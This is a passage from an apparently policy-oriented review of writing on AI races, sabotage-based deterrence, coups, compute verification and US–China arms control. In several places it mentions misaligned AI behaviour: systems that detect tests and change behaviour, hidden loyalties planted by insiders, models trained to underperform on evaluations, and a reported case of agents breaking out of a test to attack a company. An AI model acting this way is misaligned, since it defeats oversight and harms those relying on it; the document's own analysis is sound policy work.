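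Other states didn't form coalitions against Britain or the United States, probably because distant sea powers rarely wanted their territory. But an AI that could disable nuclear forces would threaten every other state's survival, however distant its owner. If the United States had such an AI, rivals might form a coalition against it, as European governments did against Napoleon.

Amodei's offer to share the benefits also has the commitment problem that hurt the Baruch Plan. China would have to stop competing first, and afterwards nothing would force the coalition to keep sharing. The coalition might well keep its word, but a Chinese government would have to trust every future American president.

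### Would rivals attack first?

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military, including nuclear-armed ones. That advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if it grew slowly, rivals could build their own systems and keep up.

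But a rival that shares these assumptions has good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It could strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears. Otherwise, force may be the rival's only way to avoid defeat. A project of this size would also be hard to hide. A rival that thought it could still win would be less likely to attack, but in such a close race nobody would have time to spare for AI safety.

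Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. They cite a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on preventive attack, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

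History mostly supports these doubts. The air strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran all hit countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. When American and Soviet officials considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's programme, both governments decided against it.

Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. They also worry that a race would give both sides another reason to fight over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

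Misjudgement is another danger. Countries can count each other's missiles by satellite, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how strong a country's AI is. Each side could enter a crisis believing it was ahead, or not knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

Leaders are also less likely to dismiss superintelligence than they were in 2024. In *人工智能大赌局* ("The Great AI Gamble"), the historian Harold James quotes Trump telling the United Nations that whoever has superintelligence wins. James thinks Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping have confused a sensible belief in AI's benefits with the idea that controlling it brings almost absolute power.

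But governments don't always act on such beliefs. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were certain that AI would decide everything. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. As long as progress looks gradual and neither side is clearly pulling ahead, a deliberate attack on data centres seems unlikely.

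### Does it pay to hold back?

Supporters of racing often say the United States has no choice because China will race regardless. This would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows what one side gets in such a game.

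| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The 0 and the 2 are swapped in the published version, so holding back is better whatever the other side does. That isn't the game Katzke and Futerman describe.

If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. An agreement would therefore make sense for both sides even if inspectors missed a great deal.

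This encouraging result depends almost entirely on setting the value of racing alone and winning at 2. If winning were worth 9, a government should hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that the other side would too. If winning were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give winning the AI race a low value because they think the winner would probably face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A president who thinks that whoever wins the race wins everything would value winning much more highly. The disagreement over whether cooperation is possible is therefore a disagreement over how good it would be to win.

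### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues accept that an AI race, like past arms races, could end in defeat or war. They add that people might also lose control of the AI itself, a danger that past arms races didn't have.

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they want. This reveals little about why a system behaves well, because one with very different goals might behave the same way during training. Many advanced systems can also tell when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do enormous harm without being hostile, by using resources that people need. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that AI systems would be seeking power by 2043.

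The closest parallel in the history of war to losing control of an advanced AI may be An Lushan, a general who turned the Tang court's own armies against it. But he had ordinary human ambitions, and other generals could fight him on roughly equal terms. History provides little evidence about how likely people are to lose control of something much more capable than they are.

The danger does give a good reason to have fewer AI projects. If five independent projects each have a 5 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study found 72 projects worldwide that aimed to build AI with general, human-like abilities.

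But this argument supports having one careful project, not racing to become the only one. If the race led the winner to cut corners and raised its risk to 25 percent, the world would be slightly worse off than with five careful projects.

Aschenbrenner answered that the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. That works only if the lead is real and the government wants to use it that way. Toby Ord, whose study of the first atomic bombs Hatz summarizes, expects key ideas to leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

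### Who could stop the winner at home?

An AI system that gave the people controlling it an advantage over every foreign army would also give them an advantage over everyone at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of it, whether company executives or security officials, would find it much easier to carry out a coup. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who wanted to protect the world from permanent dictatorship but didn't explain what would stop an American one.

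Until now, even the most powerful rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Workers went on strike, and many officials refused to take his instructions. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 hardline Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow, but commanders balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

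Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If the plotters need only three commanders, the chance rises to 51 percent, and with a fully automated army they might not need any.

Real commanders watch one another, so they don't decide independently, and refusing an order often fails to stop it. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other units killed hundreds of people or more. Most of the officers and officials who served Hitler and Stalin obeyed them. The need for human cooperation hasn't stopped every tyrant, but removing it would make tyranny easier.

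In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody inside an AI company could also give its systems a hidden loyalty, which would take effect after the army and the government had come to rely on them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. The three researchers recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and letting several institutions use the best systems.

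An AI soldier that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, but somebody has to decide which orders it will refuse. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, thinks the department was wrong to threaten the company's business but would have been right to stop using its products, because no army can let a private company switch off technology it depends on. He expects AI to make up 99 percent of the workforce in the army, the government and private business within twenty years, so he thinks people should decide now who it will answer to.

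Who controls the winner at home also affects peace abroad. A ruler with an automated army would have even less to fear from insiders than the bosses and strongmen in Weeks's study.

The American union that Daniel Deudney admires worked because no member was strong enough to dominate the rest. In a 2024 essay, Deudney and Devanshu Singh asked whether the same approach could restrain a superintelligence, which they compared to a god. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on that essay, suspect that nothing could restrain it effectively. If they are right, the best outcome might be a well-meaning despot, which is not what supporters of a democratic lead intend.

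### Can the leader afford to stay ahead?

Even a well-governed leader might not last. The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* on October 20, 2026. The website Huxiu published their essay in Chinese as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*. They call the United States and China AI empires because other countries depend on their chips, models and data centres. They argue that empires seldom fall to an outside enemy and more often run out of money, lose their subjects' consent or lose their elites' loyalty.

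Ferguson and his co-authors use Britain as their main example. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete and gave Germany a new chance to compete. Between 1900 and 1914 Britain nearly doubled its naval spending while also starting to pay old-age pensions. After two world wars, its debts forced it to sell imperial assets. They conclude that the contest between the United States and China may depend less on who builds human-level AI first than on who can pay for the race. According to Huxiu, they think a country can have any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but can hardly manage all three. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence.

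The *Dreadnought* shows how a leader's own invention can give its rivals a chance to catch up. But Britain still had the larger fleet of such ships in 1914, so the new design didn't end its lead. The wars themselves ruined Britain's finances.

The economist Andrew Watt rejects the argument about debt because he says a government that borrows in its own currency can always find the money and should worry about real resources instead. The essay does discuss real resources. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks the most advanced chips.

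If they are right, an American lead in AI might be much shorter than the period of American dominance after 1991. Its end could be dangerous, because a state that expects to fall behind has a reason to act while it is still ahead.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

A joint project would avoid much of this if it included the main rivals. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In 2024 the policy researcher Miles Brundage called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published studies of international AI projects and of a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress.

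CERN's members pool their money for experiments that none of them could easily afford alone, but they remain free to do their own physics, and the laboratory does no military work. It shows that countries can share expensive science when little power is at stake. An AI project with a monopoly would instead have to persuade great powers to give up a technology they thought would decide wars, which the Baruch Plan tried and failed to do.

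In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and, Hatz reports, found some encouragement in it. The shock of the bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have sounded naive. A comparable shock from AI might create a similar opportunity, though probably a short one. They also concluded that secrecy led to worse decisions within governments and weakened the trust that cooperation needs.

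According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND also conclude that a plan that locks in one country's advantage won't look fair to its rivals, however generous it seems to the country that proposes it. This suggests that a joint AI project would be easier to agree on while nobody is far ahead. An American government that believes it has a large lead will be tempted to offer terms like Baruch's, and China would probably reject them as Stalin did.

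AI inspectors would have some advantages over the nuclear inspectors proposed in 1946. Katzke and Futerman expect that training a superintelligence would take enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Countries could ban such projects without banning ordinary AI, and inspectors wouldn't have to learn much about other military secrets. But Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. A monopoly would then have to control a growing number of ordinary computers to stay effective.

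The 1946 plan also counted on about a year's warning if a government seized the international plants on its territory. But a finished AI model is a file, so a government that seized the computers holding it could copy and use it within hours if it had enough chips of its own. The founders of a joint project would need some other way to protect members from each other, such as dividing the model among several countries so that none could run it alone.

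Rendall and colleagues think countries might cooperate on safety research even if they can't agree on anything larger. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the code locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. No government would gain if a rival lost control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about how to prevent that.

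But AI safety methods may be harder to share than locks. A method that makes an AI system do what its owner wants also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a code lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Hatz describes work by Stafford and colleagues, who found in a model of technology races that safety spending can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

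## Does history support spreading advanced AI among rivals?

People who don't trust any single government or project with advanced AI often want several rivals to have it, so that each can stop the others from dominating. Some want governments to threaten each other's AI projects, much as the superpowers threatened each other's cities in the Cold War. Others would spread AI and good defences as widely as possible, which extends the idea of a balance of power far beyond the great powers. Still others want governments to prove to each other that nobody is getting far ahead, as the superpowers did with missiles under arms control treaties.

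### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known Cold War argument, which is that no great power could safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A government that saw such a project would therefore try to stop it. It could start with covert operations to spoil the AI's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Governments would expect this, so none would try to build superintelligence alone.

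They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other. They believe the United States and China are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to damage. To keep sabotage from escalating into war, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside.

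A calculation shows how the threat of sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country would gain 10 from a nuclear attack if nobody retaliated, and lose 1,000 if somebody did. It should expect a net loss from attacking if the chance of retaliation is above about 1 percent. Now suppose a government would also gain 10 from building superintelligence, but would lose 5 in wrecked computers and time if its project were sabotaged. It should expect a net loss from racing only if sabotage has more than about a 67 percent chance of working.

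| Value of winning | Chance of retaliation needed to deter a nuclear attack | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 67% |
| 100 | 9% | 95% |

Even a doubtful nuclear threat can deter an attacker, because it endangers cities the attacker already has. Sabotage mostly keeps a government from gaining superintelligence, so it has to be reliable to deter the attempt, and the more the government wants superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be. The threat would be stronger if sabotage might lead to nuclear war, but the saboteur would run that risk too.

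Past sabotage has rarely been that reliable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists attacks on German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear work as precedents. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment at Vemork that made heavy water for German reactor research, but the plant was running again within months. American bombers hit it that November, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying its remaining heavy water. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. North Korea, the third country on MIRI's list, has tested six nuclear bombs.

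According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable version of MAIM would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. David Abecassis, also of MIRI, argued in 2025 that the plan needed changes before it could work as deterrence, including a clearer line that governments must not cross. If AI systems can improve themselves quickly, a government that waits for proof before sabotaging a rival's project may act too late.

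In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower threatened to strike back if attacked, whereas under MAIM a government strikes first, at a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that companies may learn to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage. That would leave governments with only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

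Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a threat can discourage a government without being certain to work and that spies can learn a good deal about a rival's project. Both points are reasonable, and a government might also give up a project if it expected years of expensive interference. But leaders who believe that superintelligence would decide everything are both the most important for MAIM to deter and the hardest to discourage this way.

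MAIM also reverses one of the main lessons of the Cold War. Second-strike capability made the superpowers safer because their missiles were hard to destroy, but MAIM works only if AI projects stay easy to attack. The superpowers did accept a similar kind of exposure in a 1972 treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It limited both countries' missile defences and so left their cities open to attack, but each could accept this because its own missiles would survive to retaliate.

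Some RAND researchers therefore prefer to make AI projects harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. These measures would make an attack less tempting, but they would also make a reckless project harder to stop.

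### Would nuclear deterrence survive advanced AI?

A government has little reason to risk war over a rival's AI project unless it expects the project to ruin it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists this first among the premises of deterrence by sabotage. China would have to expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's position as a great power.

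James Fearon doubts that it would do either. He makes his case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at nearly the same moment, using a plan that nobody could test. If a country had 100 hidden launchers and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

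That figure assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a method of seeing through the ocean, which could expose every submarine at once. Fearon answers that a threatened country could respond in many ways, such as building decoys, hiding bombs on the seabed, or smuggling them into the attacker's cities as criminals smuggle drugs. He passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. Commanders could also protect their communications by cutting them off from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper.

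Fearon compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AI that made the American economy much larger wouldn't change that.

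AI could even make nuclear forces harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fears behind MAIM with the work of Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help armies deceive each other more than it helps them detect each other.

Fearon's argument is strong when AI improves gradually, because that gives a country time to build decoys and move its weapons. It's weaker if one side makes a sudden leap while the other still has its old defences. Rendall and colleagues think that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe. Chinese leaders might attack if they believed, even wrongly, that an American AI was about to disarm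 them.

If Fearon is right, China could come second in the AI race and still be safe from conquest. The great powers already have much of the protection that supporters of spreading AI hope to create. But countries without nuclear weapons would still need allies or some other defence against a country with much better AI.

### Controlling agents that have nothing to lose

Deterrence works only on someone who is afraid of losing something. In September 2026 the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued in his newsletter, *Hegemon*, that AI agents have nothing that others can threaten. He thinks the control of armies is a better model than deterrence for managing AI agents.

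Governments can still deter each other from misusing AI agents, but only if they control the agents they would use. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Rulers have long tried to keep soldiers from acting on their own by choosing loyal officers, dividing the command and keeping the army dependent on the treasury for pay. These methods can fail badly, as they did when An Lushan turned on the Tang court and when Japanese officers seized Manchuria.

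Controls that keep an army loyal can also weaken it. The Song dynasty, which reunited most of China after 960, moved its generals around so that soldiers wouldn't become loyal to any one of them. No general overthrew the dynasty, but many historians think the policy weakened its army. In 1127 invaders from the north captured the Song capital and the emperor. A government with AI agents could face the same choice, because strict limits would make the agents safer but perhaps less effective. A government with several strong rivals would be tempted to loosen those limits.

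### Many owners and better defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants power over AI spread much more widely than among a few governments. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he opposed giving any single group control of the strongest AI, even an international one. He wanted people to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology, for example by making software harder to hack and protecting people better from infectious disease. He argued that people with good defences don't need a powerful protector, and that a small community can live safely beside a large one. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it remain independent and divide power among its cantons.

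The European balance of power gives Buterin's argument some support. Eighteenth-century fortresses helped weak states survive wars with strong ones, even when their allies did little. But the balance usually involved only about five great powers. Each had territory to lose, an army its neighbours could watch, and a government that could sign a treaty. Many of the people and organizations Buterin would include have none of these.

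Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes AI as a bipolar but unequal contest between the United States and China. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. Private companies do most AI development in the United States. They invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025. The companies also understand their systems better than the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

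Competition among American companies may keep one executive from becoming too powerful, but it doesn't create a balance of power among states or protect other countries, because the American government could take over all of the companies at once. If the government failed to control the companies, they could cause trouble abroad that it hadn't chosen.

By the 1820s the British East India Company had conquered much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army. Parliament supervised it from thousands of miles away. Britain took over its territory and troops only in 1858, a century after the company's conquests began and a year after much of its Indian army rebelled. Governments can bring a powerful company under control, but they may not do so until after a disaster.

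### When everyone else catches up

Some companies let anyone download their AI models. In October 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

Lags this short make a monopoly hard to keep, and they also give dangerous abilities to people no government can deter. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave large organizations early access so they could repair their software. It expected others, including people outside anyone's control, to match the model within six to 18 months.

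Whether spreading advanced AI helps attackers or defenders may change as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose an attacker and a defender search separately, with equally good tools, for the 100 flaws in a program. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed.

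| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools make the program less safe until each side finds half of the flaws, and safer after that. This is encouraging for Buterin, but the world would first have to get through the dangerous period. An attacker may need only one flaw, and hospitals or power companies can take months to install a repair. The example also assumes that defenders get the new tools as early as attackers do, so there is good reason to give them early access.

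Better technology may never come to favour the defender against engineered diseases. A virus spreads by itself, but a government has to make billions of doses of a vaccine and persuade people to take them. Fearon considers engineered disease a bigger danger than a war between great powers. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly disease, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

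The number of owners matters even if almost all of them are careful. If nine governments each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9 percent. With 500 owners, it is about 39 percent. Waltz thought more nuclear states could make the world safer, but he was writing about states, whose capitals could be destroyed in retaliation.

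So a balance among a few great powers might be safer than giving the strongest AI to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want such a balance, in which the great powers deter each other. They would keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting the files that contain the models, and training AI systems to refuse harmful requests. But Hatz notes that a club of advanced countries could deepen the world's inequalities, a complaint many people also make about the nuclear non-proliferation system. Segal thinks that if AI can speed up its own development, countries in the middle may never catch up.

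### Proving that nobody is far ahead

Governments might worry less about a rival's AI if they could check how strong it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each advanced AI chip in a case with a second processor that records what the chip does. For example, the processor could confirm that a company used less than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing how the model works. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

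Petrie and colleagues suggest several ways to use such chips to keep one country from getting far ahead. A leading country could let a rival run its best model on sealed chips in the rival's own territory. The rival could use the model in private, and the leader couldn't take it back, but the rival couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards. A government could also prove that its AI lacked certain dangerous abilities. In the strictest version, the chips would be unable to train a very large model unless several governments approved.

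Rivals would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could build the protective enclosure for the other's chips, or that one bloc's enclosure could fit inside the other's. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart about one in a thousand finished devices.

If a government secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. If it altered 5,000, they would have a 99 percent chance. These odds should discourage a government from training a huge model on altered chips. But stealing a finished model might take only one altered device, which inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of testing.

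Testing what a model can do is also difficult. Petrie and colleagues say nobody yet has a dependable way to catch a developer who trains a model to do badly on tests. Inspectors who board a submarine can tell it isn't a fishing boat, but people testing an AI model might miss its hidden abilities.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, which satellites could count. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Limits on computing power could have a similar result, because AI developers would try to get more out of each chip.

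In the same year, many countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It had no inspections, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

AI is at least as hard to sort into military and civilian uses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would have to see so many military and commercial secrets that governments wouldn't accept a traditional treaty. They propose a smaller "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies that would make military AI easy to recognize, for instance with special hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. But a government that planned to cheat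 would have a strong incentive to make its military AI look civilian.

### What historians recommend

In a June 2026 essay, Niall Ferguson called for an arms control agreement between the United States and China that covers AI. He also published a shorter version as *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*. He compares the present to the years of the American atomic monopoly, but argues that China has less reason to expect American restraint than the Soviet Union had then. China might therefore act first by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. This would challenge the United States to defend the island's chip factories even though China had not invaded or blockaded Taiwan.

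Ferguson wants the two countries to limit their own competition and use their joint lead to keep models like Mythos from spreading. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation system of the late 1960s. He admits that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up, but he thinks China should agree sooner because it is behind and therefore in danger.

History gives China a good reason to refuse. Stalin, who was also behind and in danger in 1946, rejected the Baruch Plan and built a bomb. A country that accepts limits while it is behind may never catch up. Ferguson's plan is more likely to work if the limits apply mainly to the leading country, or if that country irreversibly shares its technology, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. It would be hard to persuade an American president to accept either.

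Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, James Lindsay reports on an interview with Odd Arne Westad, who sees similarities between the present and the years before the First World War. Power was spreading to new countries then too, nationalism was growing, and few people expected a murder in the Balkans to matter elsewhere. Westad's main advice is to end small conflicts before they grow. Lindsay thinks this may be even more urgent now because news travels instantly and AI is starting to make some decisions in place of people.

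Rivals should try to contain their disputes whether power is concentrated or dispersed. Europe's ambassadors succeeded in doing this during the Balkan Wars but failed in 1914. With more AI powers, there would be more disputes to contain, and AI systems that react within seconds might leave ambassadors no time to meet.

The United States and China have made a modest start. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced on September 25, 2026, that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

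The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The superpowers took another nine years to agree to limit their long-range missiles. According to Segal, many leaders of AI companies think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.
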